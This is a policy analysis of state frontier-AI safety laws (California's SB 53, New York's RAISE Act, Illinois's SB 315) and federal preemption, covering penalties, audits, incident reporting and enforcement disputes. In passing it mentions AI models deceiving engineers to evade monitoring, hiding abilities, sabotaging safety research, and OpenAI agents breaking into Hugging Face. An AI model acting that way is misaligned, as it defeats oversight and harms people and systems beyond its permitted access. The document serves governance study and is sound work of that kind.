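A $1 million penalty is about 0.2% of annual revenue for a company just above the $500 million threshold, and a far smaller share for the leading developers. The total could be larger if each day or each model counts as a separate violation, but the Act does not specify how to count violations. It also gives the state no power to delay a release or take a model off the market.

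Business groups called a $1 million penalty excessive for what could be a paperwork error and asked for 60 days to correct mistakes before the state could sue. SB 53 has no such grace period, but $1 million is the maximum, and a court could set a much smaller penalty for a missing web page.

### What the legislature cut, and why

In July 2025, Senator Scott Wiener announced in *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure* that the bill would become a transparency law based on the expert group's recommendations. That version was considerably stronger than the one Newsom signed. Starting in 2030, an independent auditor would have checked every year whether a developer had substantially complied with its own protocol, and would have sent the Attorney General a summary within 30 days of finishing. The 2030 start date was meant to give the new AI auditing industry time to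 grow.

Amendments in early September removed the audits, raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million, cut the maximum penalty by 90%, and barred cities and counties from making their own rules on catastrophic risk from frontier developers. The Assembly committee said these and other changes would "address opposition concerns." Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, likewise wrote that lobbying by the technology industry had weakened the bill.

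The higher revenue threshold seems inconsistent with that explanation, because business groups had told the committee that the bill should give less weight to company size. CalChamber and two technology associations cited DeepSeek as proof that smaller companies can build powerful models, and wanted the law to be based on a model's risk. The amendments instead exempted more companies from the main duties.

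Anthropic supported the bill, arguing that without a shared legal minimum, developers might cut back on safety work and disclosure in order to compete. The law prevents this only to the extent that the minimum is meaningful and someone checks compliance. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that without audits, the state has no systematic way to verify compliance and has to rely on journalists, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's own suspicions. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on carrying out the Act, takes a more favorable view, describing a bargain in which companies design their own safety practices and government bodies check their claims. But it too concludes that California needs to strengthen its capacity to evaluate AI systems and make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents.

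The amendments also removed the Attorney General's power to update, by regulation, the definition of who is covered. Instead, the state's Department of Technology must send the legislature recommendations by January 1, 2027, and every year after that. The department must consider how easily a company can tell in advance whether it is covered, and whether outsiders can check. It can recommend a test based on what models can do instead of the computing power used to train them. As FPF's *California's SB 53* notes, these are only recommendations, so changing a definition now takes a new law.

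The Act's computing threshold could become a serious weakness. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection warned that, as training becomes more efficient, developers may need less computing power to build a model capable of catastrophic harm. A model trained using 10^26 or fewer operations is not a frontier model under the Act, however capable it is. Its developer does not have to publish a transparency report for it, and the Act only encourages the developer to report incidents involving it.

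### What developers published, and how reviewers scored it

Twelve companies, including most of the large developers, had already published frameworks when the Act took effect. Some revised theirs in the first months. Anthropic issued version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy on February 24, 2026. That month it also published a risk report whose topics included sabotage by its own models inside the company. Delaney and colleagues treat such reports as an example for others.

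The most detailed public assessment of the frameworks dates from a few weeks before the Act took effect. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored all twelve for the organization SaferAI in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, using 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They gave quotations and reasons for each of the 780 scores.

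Anthropic scored highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%, with a median of 18%. Stelling and colleagues calculated that a company matching the best of the twelve on every criterion would score 54%.

| Area | Median score | Score from matching the best company on every criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analyzing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |
| Reducing risks | 21% | 54% |
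| Governance | 20% | 75% |

The gap is widest in governance, including who makes safety decisions and who checks them. Other industries worked out much of this long ago, so AI companies have less excuse for being vague. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit, and the median score for having a senior executive in charge of risk was also zero.

All twelve scored below 25% on stating how much risk they would accept. They tended to use words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without saying how to measure them. Most scored close to zero on plans to look for dangers not yet identified. For loss of control, companies usually described research they hoped to do instead of safeguards they would apply.

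The percentages are easy to misread because Stelling and colleagues compared young AI companies with industries that have had decades to develop their practices. They scored what the documents promise, which may differ from what the companies do, and some of the scoring was a matter of judgment. They did not test compliance with SB 53, which has no minimum standard. A framework that scored 8% might satisfy the Act if it addressed the ten subjects and the company followed it.

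The wording they found affects enforcement more directly. Most companies used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for important steps, including a pause in development. These phrases leave the decision to the company, so a prosecutor can do little with them. Several companies measured their risk against that of competitors, so standards could fall across the industry without anyone breaking a promise. Some had weakened commitments without a clear justification. SB 53 now requires companies to publish a justification for material changes, which should at least make weakened commitments easier to see.

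### The Midas Project's allegation against OpenAI

The first public allegation of a violation came about five weeks after the Act took effect. In early February 2026, OpenAI released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. It was the first model OpenAI rated "High" for cybersecurity risk under its Preparedness Framework, meaning it might help cause significant harm through cyberattacks. The Midas Project, a watchdog group that had supported SB 53, accused OpenAI of breaking its own framework (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*).

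The Midas Project argued that the framework requires special safeguards for a model with a High cybersecurity rating, and that OpenAI did not appear to have put them in place before release. These safeguards protect against misbehavior by the model itself, such as deceiving people, hiding its abilities or sabotaging safety research.

OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework. It said the extra safeguards are necessary only when high cybersecurity risk occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. The company said that GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown that ability in its tests and that internal experts agreed. But it admitted that the framework's wording was ambiguous and said it had tried to clarify it in the safety report released with the model.

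This defense had two weak points. First, OpenAI acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy and relied on substitute tests, and the Midas Project noted that an earlier, less capable OpenAI model had already led the world on benchmarks of autonomous work. Second, the company could have revised any unclear wording before the release. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of Encode, an advocacy group that sponsored SB 53, did not find the wording ambiguous at all.

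The dispute exposes a problem with making companies' own documents enforceable. Companies wrote their frameworks as policies, often in loose language, but a court would now have to read one almost as if it were a statute. The Act does not say whose reading prevails when the wording is unclear. Its good-faith exemption covers false statements but not the separate duty to follow the framework, so an honest misreading might still be a violation, though presumably a less severe one. If OpenAI's clarification materially changed its framework, rather than explaining what it had always meant, the company had 30 days to publish the revised version with a justification.

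Tyler Johnston, the founder of the Midas Project, called the possible violation "especially embarrassing" because the law requires so little. The Attorney General's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. As of early December 2026, there appears to be no public ruling on whether OpenAI broke the Act.

### What the state has done so far

Much of the information that would show whether companies comply is confidential. Outsiders cannot tell whether Cal OES has a full set of internal-use summaries or hardly any. At a hearing on August 10, 2026, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the committee that handled the bill, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53," according to Mission Local. The annual summaries due from January 2027 will give the first official figures but will not name companies.

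The same hearing came after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face. A Cal OES official testified that the break-in did not meet the Act's reporting threshold. In November, California sued OpenAI over the break-in.

OpenAI lobbied against SB 53 in 2025, but in August 2026 it called for the law to be strengthened, Fortune (2026) reported. One expert told the magazine that tougher rules might also protect OpenAI's lead by hindering competitors.

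On September 18, Newsom ordered state agencies to prepare stronger measures. LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) described the order as reviving parts of the bill he had vetoed two years earlier. He also told agencies to speed up work on two recently signed laws about auditors. *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026) explains that SB 813 creates a class of state-credentialed auditors and that AB 1405 sets up a registry of AI auditors from 2029. Neither law requires developers to hire an auditor.

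*Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) sets out the recommendations, which came out on November 18. The state would write mandatory baseline safety standards for all AI companies, and independent testers would check models during training, development and deployment. Companies would report more kinds of incident and keep a verified way to shut their models down, and the state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. California could also cap *recursive self-improvement*, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input.

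These proposals, which are not yet law, would replace much of SB 53's reliance on promises that companies write for themselves. Moses notes that a new California statute usually takes effect the following January, and that an ordinary bill can take effect sooner only if two-thirds of the legislature votes for it.

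## New York's RAISE Act

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, has had two quite different versions. The first, which the legislature passed on June 12, 2025, would have barred developers from releasing a frontier model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on condition that lawmakers rewrite it. On March 27, 2026, she signed the rewritten version, which closely follows California's SB 53 and takes effect on January 1, 2027.

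### The bill passed in June 2025

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), the text that both houses approved, defined critical harm as the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in damage. For harm to qualify, a large developer's model had to cause or "materially enable" it in one of two ways. Either the harm came from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or the model acted without meaningful human intervention in a way that would be a serious enough crime if a human did it.

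The bill was more lenient toward developers when a person used a model to do harm. It attributed the harm to the developer only if the developer's activities were a substantial factor, reasonable precautions could have prevented or reduced the harm, and the person's conduct was foreseeable as a "probable consequence" of what the developer did. Even a reckless release might make a terrorist attack only slightly more likely, so a company could argue that an attack was never the probable result. An earlier print of the bill, also published by the New York State Senate, required only that the developer had made the harm "substantially easier or more likely." The change probably left the bill much stronger against models that do harm on their own than against misuse.

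Like SB 1047, the bill covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million of computing power to train. It also covered models made by *knowledge distillation*, in which a developer uses a large model or its outputs to train a smaller one with similar abilities, if the smaller model's own computing cost exceeded $5 million. At $2 per chip-hour on H100s running at 40% of peak, a distilled model trained with 10^25 operations would cost about $14 million, so the bill would have covered it even though it used only a tenth of the operations otherwise required. But the duties applied only to developers that had spent more than $100 million in total on training frontier models, so a start-up that had spent less would have had no duties for a model it distilled from another company's.

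Before deploying a frontier model, a large developer had to publish a safety and security protocol, keep test records detailed enough for the tests to be repeated, and put safeguards in place, much as under SB 1047. It could not deploy a model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. "Deploy" included the developer's own use of the model, except for purposes such as developing or evaluating it, so a developer could not always have avoided the ban by keeping a dangerous model in-house.

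The Future of Privacy Forum's *TFAIA RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2025) classed this ban as strict liability, which is partly right because the bill made no exception for a developer that honestly believed its model was safe. But a court would still have had to find the risk unreasonable, which involves much the same weighing of dangers against precautions as an ordinary negligence case.

The maximum penalty was $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. The Attorney General could also ask for a court order, which might have stopped a release.

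An earlier print of the RAISE Act required annual audits and protected whistleblowers, including contractors and unpaid advisers. According to the legislative history on Open States, lawmakers replaced it on June 9 with a version that had neither provision, three days before the vote and months before the governor signed the act. Some summaries mistakenly list both provisions as part of the bill.

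### The bargain with the governor

The legislature did not deliver the bill to Hochul until December 9. New York governors often sign a bill on the understanding that lawmakers will amend it through a second bill, called a *chapter amendment*. The law firm Davis Polk reports that Hochul approved the bill on December 19 on the condition that agreed amendments be made. *New York Governor Kathy Hochul signs RAISE Act to regulate AI safety*, a news item that cites The New York Times, reports that lobbying by the technology industry led her to propose scaling back the bill.

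By its own terms, the original bill took effect on March 19, 2026, 90 days after signing. Hochul signed the amendment eight days later, so the ban on risky releases seems to have been in force for about a week.

Hochul publicly defended the final law as consistent with California's. Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* (2025) quotes her as saying that it created "a unified benchmark among the country's leading tech states." She signed it a week after President Trump's executive order against state AI laws, when matching rules in two large states may have looked easier to defend than different ones. A shared standard also saves companies from writing two sets of documents. But consistency does not explain why the shared standard should be the weaker one, and New York still departed from California's text where it wanted to. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety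 Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* notes that the final version kept several important provisions from the original bill.

| | Passed June 2025 | Final law |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum harm | 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from one incident |
| Frontier models | More than 10^26 operations and $100 million in computing cost, plus some distilled models | More than 10^26 operations |
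| Developers with most of the duties | More than $100 million spent on training frontier models | More than $500 million in annual revenue |
| Releasing an unreasonably risky model | Banned | Allowed unless the developer's own framework forbids it |
| Maximum penalty | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

The final law copies its definition of harm word for word from California's law, and this definition is in some ways wider than the one it replaced. The casualty threshold is lower, and a model that evades human control can qualify without committing a crime. Gluck (2026), in *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act*, points out that the final law also drops the "probable consequence" test. A developer's model now only has to "materially contribute" to the harm. But the definition has much less effect than before, because it now mainly determines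 what a developer must write about and report.

The revenue test also changes who is covered. A start-up that had spent $200 million on training but had almost no revenue would have had every duty under the first version. Under the final law, as in California, it has only the lighter duties of a smaller frontier developer, and the Attorney General cannot seek penalties from it under the Act.

The bill's sponsors, state senator Andrew Gounardes and Assemblymember Alex Bores, welcomed the signed law in the New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law*. In a June 2025 statement, Gounardes had compared the original bill to rules on seatbelts and airbags (New York State Senate, 2025). The comparison suited the original bill, which required safeguards. The final law is closer to a requirement that developers publish their own safety policies and follow them.

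Other critics thought even the weaker law went too far. A White House official said "a patchwork of conflicting state laws" would undermine American innovation (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). For frontier models the conflict is small, because New York and California use the same definitions and a company can satisfy both laws by following the stricter rule wherever they differ.

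Reason Foundation's *New York's RAISE Act expands executive power over AI* objects that the Act moves power from the legislature to the executive. It wrongly says the Act requires annual independent reviews, but its main objection has some merit for the final version. The final law gives an agency the power to write rules, which the June 2025 bill did not.

### What New York adds to California's model

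New York gives developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with California's 15 days. Under the final text (New York State Senate, 2026), the 72 hours start when the developer either determines that an incident has occurred or learns enough to form a "reasonable belief" that one has. Suppose engineers reviewing logs on Monday morning find evidence that a model may have deceived them to get around monitoring, in a way that materially raised catastrophic risk. If the evidence supports a reasonable belief, the report is due by Thursday morning, and the company can amend it later.

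The faster deadline applies to a short list of events. The first version of the act required developers to report stolen weights, failed controls or unrequested autonomous behavior if the event gave "demonstrable evidence" of increased risk, even if nobody was hurt. The final law uses California's list, in which deception by a model is the only event that can qualify without harm. New York's office will therefore receive reports of the same kinds of incidents as California's, but sooner.

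Both states require a large developer's safety framework to cover the same ten subjects. California requires the developer to describe how it "approaches" each one, while New York requires it to describe "in detail" how it "handles" each one. Gluck thinks the change of verb may make no practical difference. The words "in detail" could matter more, since the Attorney General can seek a penalty if a published document is not "compliant." A company that covers outside testing in one vague sentence might satisfy California's law but face a penalty in New York. If it publishes a single framework for both states, it would in effect have to follow New York's wording in California too.

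Two smaller differences from California's law give New York more control. Both states require large developers to send summaries of risk from internal use every three months by default, but a developer that wants a different schedule needs the state's agreement in New York and only has to inform the state in California. Both states may also let developers follow a federal incident-reporting standard instead of the state's, but New York still requires copies of the federal reports.

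The largest addition is a new office in the Department of Financial Services, the state's regulator of banks and insurers. The office receives the reports and can write rules to carry out the Act. It may consider requiring more reporting or publication, such as information after an incident or copies of frameworks. This lets New York close some gaps without new legislation, whereas California's Department of Technology can only recommend changes to definitions. However, the Act does not clearly let the office set safety standards, and the office probably cannot change the 10^26 threshold because it is in the statute.

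A large frontier developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York without filing a disclosure statement with the office. The statement gives the company's names, addresses and three points of contact. A private company must also list everyone who owns at least 5% of it or did in the previous five years. A publicly traded company must list only owners of 50% or more, perhaps because federal securities law already requires large shareholders to identify themselves. Developers must renew the statement at least every two years.

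This resembles a license, but the Act gives the office no explicit power to refuse a filing. The office can fine a company $1,000 for each day it fails to file or leaves false information uncorrected. A year's delay would cost $365,000, which is trivial for a company with revenue above $500 million. The list of registered developers that the office must publish may be more useful. California has no such list, so outsiders have to work out for themselves which companies its law covers.

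Large developers also pay for the office in "pro rata" shares, but the Act does not specify whether the shares depend on revenue, the number of models or something else. If the office cost $10 million a year and ten companies split the cost equally, each would pay $1 million a year, the same amount as the maximum penalty for a first violation.

Placing the office in a financial regulator may also make it easier to share reports with other states. The Act lets the office pass confidential reports to other government bodies. Narayan (2026), in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, proposes sending them to other states through a secure platform that financial regulators already use. However, the reports' exemption from New York's public records law would not necessarily bind another state.

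### What the law leaves out and how far it reaches

The final law does not require audits, which Illinois will require from 2028. It also has no whistleblower protection of its own, though section 740 of New York's Labor Law partly fills that gap by protecting workers who report violations of law or a substantial and specific danger to public safety. Unlike California's law, the Act does not require companies to run an anonymous internal reporting channel.

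The opening findings of the final law still mention developers "taking due care," but no operative clause requires it. The section on violations also no longer gives the Attorney General the power to seek court orders, although Gluck's comparison still lists it. The Act preserves remedies under other laws, so the Attorney General may have another way to seek such orders.

Accredited colleges and universities in New York are exempt when they do academic research, and so is Empire AI, a state-backed computing consortium. The exemption has little effect today because most universities cannot afford training runs above 10^26 operations. It could matter later, since a large university with a hospital can easily take in more than $500 million a year. Businesses that only license, host or build on other companies' models are not frontier developers, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency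 and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains.

The Act applies only to models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part" in New York. This presumably covers a chatbot that New Yorkers can use, wherever its developer is based, and an open-weight model once someone runs it in the state. It may not cover a model that a company uses only internally and outside the state. If staff in California use an unreleased model on servers in Texas, the company could argue that it does not have to give New York a summary of the risks, even if it is the company's most capable model.

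### Preparations for January 2027

Hochul had announced the new Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT) in January 2026, but its first full-time employee joined only in September. Spangler reports that Marc Gilman, a technology lawyer who had run compliance at an AI security company, became deputy director, responsible for introducing the Act. DIGIT opened its registration portal on November 10, and large developers have until January 1 to register.

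On November 17 Attorney General Letitia James announced a unit to enforce the RAISE Act and other AI safety laws. EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reported that James had chosen Cristy Phillips to lead it and was still hiring staff. Hochul has also announced a state research center that will examine whether AI systems are secure and whether they can produce dangerous results, according to CBS News' *Gov. Hochul establishes New York Center for AI Responsibility and Research* (2026). The Act does not require developers to give the center or DIGIT access to their models.

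As of early December 2026, the Department appears to have made no widely reported proposal for rules beyond registration. Hochul said in September that the state could look into safeguards such as a "kill switch" for AI systems. DIGIT's rulemaking power mostly concerns information, so requiring such a switch would probably take another act of the legislature.

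## Illinois's SB 315 and its mandatory audits

Illinois is the first state to require outside audits of frontier AI developers. Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on July 6, 2026. The Act uses the same definitions as California's SB 53, and most of its duties already exist in California or New York. But from 2028, Illinois will also require every large frontier developer to hire an independent auditor each year to check whether it follows its own safety framework, which neither of those states requires.

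### How the audit works

Section 10(d) of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires large frontier developers to hire an auditor starting on January 1, 2028, or 90 days after they first qualify as large frontier developers, whichever is later. The Act does not set a deadline for finishing an audit or specify the period it must cover. Since Illinois's framework requirement starts on the same day, an audit early in 2028 would have little compliance to examine.

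The developer chooses its own auditor. The Act doesn't require the auditor to hold a license or certificate, but the auditor must have "demonstrated competence," including experience employing or contracting with people who have technical expertise in the safety of frontier models. An accounting firm could therefore qualify by working with such specialists.

Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other. This clearly excludes a firm that owns shares in the developer. The Act does not define "financial interest," so it is less clear whether the rule also excludes an accounting firm that sells the developer consulting services. The developer may pay for the audit but may not make the payment depend on the results. It can still hire a different auditor the following year, so an auditor who wants repeat business has a reason to be lenient.

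The developer must give the auditor all materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of what it publishes under the Act. To protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, national security or public safety, the developer may impose confidentiality, restrict notes and copies, and require the auditor to read documents on the developer's premises. The Act does not specify who decides what is reasonably necessary, and it does not expressly give the auditor access to the models.

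The lead auditor must sign a report that includes:

- whether the developer has substantially complied with section 10
- any material deviations, the reasons for them and recommended improvements
- a detailed assessment of the developer's internal controls, including the authority it gives to the senior staff responsible
- the audit's method and the information the auditor reviewed
- the people involved, their conflicts of interest and how the auditor manages such conflicts

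Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a high-level summary and a redacted copy. It must also send the redacted copy to the Attorney General and to the Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security, which administers the Act. Either office can request access to the report, but the Act entitles it only to a redacted version. Because the developer makes the redactions, officials may find it hard to tell whether they hide trade secrets or embarrassing findings. The developer must keep the full report while the model is deployed and for five years afterward. The Act also exempts any unredacted reports in the state's possession from the public records law, so legislators may have expected the state to obtain some, perhaps through a lawsuit.

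### What the auditor checks

METR calls the required audit a "procedural compliance audit." The auditor checks whether the developer wrote, published and followed its framework and published the required transparency reports. The Act does not require the auditor to test a model or judge whether its safeguards are good enough.

The audit covers compliance only with section 10 of the Act, although *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes it as covering the whole Act. Incident reporting and whistleblower protection are in other sections, so the auditor does not have to check whether the company reported an incident on time. Section 10 does include the ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk. To check compliance with the ban, an auditor might have to compare a company's public claims with its internal test results, which comes closer to examining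 safety.

A company could pass the audit with a weak framework. Suppose its only test for biological weapons risk is a multiple-choice quiz, and its framework requires extra safeguards only if a model scores above 95%. The framework provides for outside testing where the company considers it "appropriate." A new model scores 93%, so the company releases it without extra safeguards and accurately summarizes the result in its transparency report. Expert biologists might have found that the model could guide a novice through the hardest steps of making a pathogen, but the company did not consult any. The auditor finds that the company has complied, because the framework addresses all ten required subjects, staff ran the quiz and applied the threshold, and the published summary matches the records.

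Suppose a competitor promises that two outside teams will test every model before release, but uses only one team because of a deadline. The auditor would probably report a material deviation, and the Attorney General could seek a penalty. The competitor would get a worse report despite testing its model more thoroughly. Audits could therefore give companies another reason to promise little, unless customers and regulators read the frameworks as well as the audit results.

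### Why a procedural audit may still be worth having

Without audits, a company can publish a framework and quietly ignore it. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes a shift from documenting how a company manages risk to showing that its processes work as intended. It compares Illinois's audits to those under the EU's Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms.

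An audit might have helped in the dispute over OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, where the Midas Project had to rely on public documents. An auditor could have read internal records and determined which safeguards were in place. The auditor's interpretation of OpenAI's ambiguous wording would not have bound a court, but the public would have had an account from someone other than OpenAI or its critics.

The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) defends the audit's limited scope. Experts still disagree about how to measure a model's safety, so it is easier to check whether a company did what it promised. But the center accepts that an auditor can do little with a commitment such as "we may also solicit external expert input." It wants companies to write more concrete frameworks and other states to set standards for what an adequate framework contains.

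The assessment of internal controls may be the most useful part of the audit. Stelling and colleagues found that internal audit and executive responsibility for risk were among the weakest points in companies' frameworks. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) suggests that companies could prepare by appointing a chief AI safety officer, giving the board oversight of catastrophic risk and writing down how staff should escalate incidents. The Act does not specifically require any of these, but an auditor would have to assess whatever controls the company has.

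Some supporters worry that lawmakers will stop there. Jonathan Iwry, a fellow at the Wharton Accountable AI Lab, called such requirements "foundational safeguards" and asked whether they would lead to stronger rules or become the long-term norm (Schweikert, 2026, *Bill Regulating Powerful AI Models Advances*).

### Support, opposition and the supply of auditors

The bill's backers announced it on May 13, 2026, and both houses had passed it by May 27. The Senate voted 52–5 and the House 110–0 (Schweikert, *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill*, 2026). OpenAI, Anthropic and the nonprofit Secure AI supported it. A month earlier, the two companies had been backing opposing AI bills in the state (Fortune, *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic’s latest battleground*, 2026). Nathan Calvin of Encode was "pleasantly surprised" that OpenAI endorsed mandatory audits (Politico, *Inside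 the next phase of OpenAI’s political strategy*, 2026).

OpenAI's support has limits. Its chief global affairs officer, Lehane (2026), argues in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* that states should share a baseline that includes independent audits, but that federal experts should handle "highly technical reviews". A procedural audit fits that position because it verifies a company's disclosures without giving the state a role in testing models.

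Most of the opposition came from technology trade groups, which focused on the audit. NetChoice asked Pritzker to veto the bill or at least strike section 10(d). Its vice president of government affairs wrote in *Illinois SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (Bos, 2026) that companies would have to hire "non-existent auditors to perform undefined audits against non-existent standards." Another trade group, CCIA, asked Illinois in *SB 315- Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (Veto Request)* (2026) to study the question first, as Virginia and Connecticut were doing. Virginia's study covers whether objective measures of AI risk exist and whether the state could license independent verifiers.

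Qualified auditors are scarce, though perhaps less so than Bos suggests. Latham & Watkins expects few candidates at first, because financial auditors may lack AI safety expertise, while safety researchers may lack audit experience or institutional independence. Representative Daniel Didech, the House sponsor, said that small specialist firms and large international accounting firms could already do the work. Only a handful of developers are likely to need an audit in 2028, so a small industry would be enough by then, provided its firms combine audit and AI safety skills. They have about 18 months from the signing to prepare.

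A harder problem is that the Act requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices," but nobody has settled what those are for frontier AI safety. This objection is weaker against the audit Illinois chose, which checks whether companies follow their written procedures, than it would be against an audit of whether models are safe. Auditors in fields such as cybersecurity already do similar checks. NetChoice's *Testimony in Opposition to Illinois SB 315* (2026) called the requirement "theater," partly because auditors could not measure "unreasonable" risk, but the enacted law contains no ban on unreasonable risk for them to apply.

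Auditors will still have to decide questions the Act leaves open, such as how many promises a developer can break and still be in "substantial" compliance. The NYU center suggests that the state could issue nonbinding guidance. California's new system of state-credentialed auditors might also help.

Senate Republican leader John Curran complained that he saw nothing to stop "my next-door neighbor" from serving as an auditor. In response to this and other complaints, legislators amended the bill to clarify who could do the job, what an audit should include and how to protect confidential information. The amendments also delayed the audits by a year. The audit requirement applies only above the $500 million revenue threshold, which weakens the objection from Jeremy Kudon of the American Innovators Network, a coalition of smaller AI companies, that audits would be expensive for start-ups with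 few or no lawyers. His other point, that this figure will seem less exceptional as the industry grows, is stronger because the Act does not raise the threshold over time.

### The Act's other duties and the two start dates

The Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, except for the framework and audit requirements, which apply from January 1, 2028. The delay will make little difference to the framework requirement, because California already requires a framework and New York will from January 2027. Unlike California and New York, Illinois also requires the risk summaries in companies' transparency reports to be machine-readable.

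From the first date, a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in Illinois without a current disclosure statement. The statement is much like New York's, but the developer must renew it every year instead of every two years. The developer must renew it sooner after a material change or a transfer of the model's ownership. As in New York, the penalty for a missing or false statement is $1,000 a day, and large developers share the cost of administering the Act.

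Developers have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, as in New York, and must notify both the Attorney General and the emergency management agency. If the danger is imminent, they have 24 hours, the same rule as in California.

The strongest whistleblower rules protect covered employees, as in California. These employees can report to the Attorney General, federal authorities, the emergency management agency or suitable people inside the company, or use the Attorney General's Workplace Rights Hotline. Illinois and California both require large companies to have an anonymous internal reporting channel, although Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) treats Illinois's requirement as an advance on California's law.

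SB 315 bans retaliation, but the enrolled text does not list it among the violations that carry a civil penalty and creates no private right to sue. An employee who suffers retaliation may therefore have to rely on Illinois's general Whistleblower Act. METR notes that SB 315 also amends that act to protect good-faith disclosure of any violation. The amendment does not specify who must receive the disclosure, so it may protect employees who go to the press.

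The main civil penalties match New York's, at up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. Only the Attorney General can sue for them. They apply to the same violations as California's penalties, and also to skipping the audit. An unfavorable audit is not itself a violation, but it could give the Attorney General evidence of one.

A developer may eventually be able to follow a federal standard instead of the Act. Illinois allows this for the Act more broadly, while California and New York allow it only for incident reporting (Wilson Sonsini, 2026). To qualify, the federal standard must include independent audits at least roughly as strict as Illinois's. The Act also bars Illinois cities and counties from regulating frontier models.

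Lawmakers in Michigan and Massachusetts have introduced similar bills. Neither state had enacted one when Illinois became the third state with such a law, and neither appears to have enacted one since, as of early December 2026. Connecticut's SB 5 adopts part of this approach. According to Wilson Sonsini, it uses the same thresholds for computing power and revenue. It has protected whistleblowers from retaliation since October 1, 2026, and will require anonymous reporting channels from January 1, 2027.

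## Federal proposals in the United States and preemption of state laws

As of early December 2026, no federal statute requires AI developers to disclose or reduce catastrophic risk. President Trump has used executive orders to discourage state regulation and set up voluntary reviews of new models. Members of Congress have written several bills and drafts, and the most developed would replace much of what California, New York and Illinois have enacted.

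### Executive orders and voluntary reviews

Congress has repeatedly declined to block state AI laws without a federal law to replace them. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove a moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill. Republican leaders tried again that November, as Quinlan reported in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (2025), but Congress passed that year's defense bill without the preemption language they wanted.

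On December 11, 2025, while that bill was still before the Senate, Trump signed an executive order directing the Attorney General to form an AI Litigation Task Force to challenge state AI laws in court, and the Commerce Department to identify the laws it considered most burdensome. The order also threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states with those laws. California had the most to lose because it had enacted more AI regulations since 2016 than any other state, according to The Markup's *State AI regulation is in the crosshairs of Trump executive order* (2025). The order also called for recommendations to Congress on a national framework that would override conflicting state laws, and the White House released those recommendations in March 2026.

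An executive order cannot override a state law by itself. The Constitution makes federal laws supreme over state laws, and only Congress can pass federal laws. An executive order instructs federal agencies, so it can affect a state only through powers that the Constitution or a statute already provides. Agency regulations can override state law where Congress has given the agency that authority, but no statute clearly does so for the safety of frontier models. The privacy group EPIC's argument that neither a president nor an agency can erase state AI laws, reported in Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026), is therefore slightly too broad for agencies.

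The task force therefore has to persuade a judge that a state law conflicts with an existing federal law or the Constitution. It could argue that the law places too heavy a burden on commerce between states, but that argument became harder to win in 2023, when the Supreme Court upheld a California rule on pork that mostly affected farmers elsewhere. It could also argue that making a company publish its views on catastrophic risk violates the company's freedom of speech. In 2024 a federal appeals court blocked parts of a California law that made social media companies report on how they moderate content. A state could reply that a safety framework describes a company's own practices and is closer to ordinary product disclosure.

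Addicting Info's *Who gets to regulate AI?* treats a case about Colorado's AI law as the test of these powers. That law was written to prevent discrimination in decisions such as hiring. A ruling on it would not settle whether SB 53 or the RAISE Act is valid.

In early June 2026, Trump also signed an order setting up voluntary federal reviews of new frontier models, with an emphasis on cybersecurity. A voluntary accord followed in September. The reviews can alert officials to a danger before a model is released, but a developer that disagrees with the officials can release it anyway. Developers' duties under state law stay the same.

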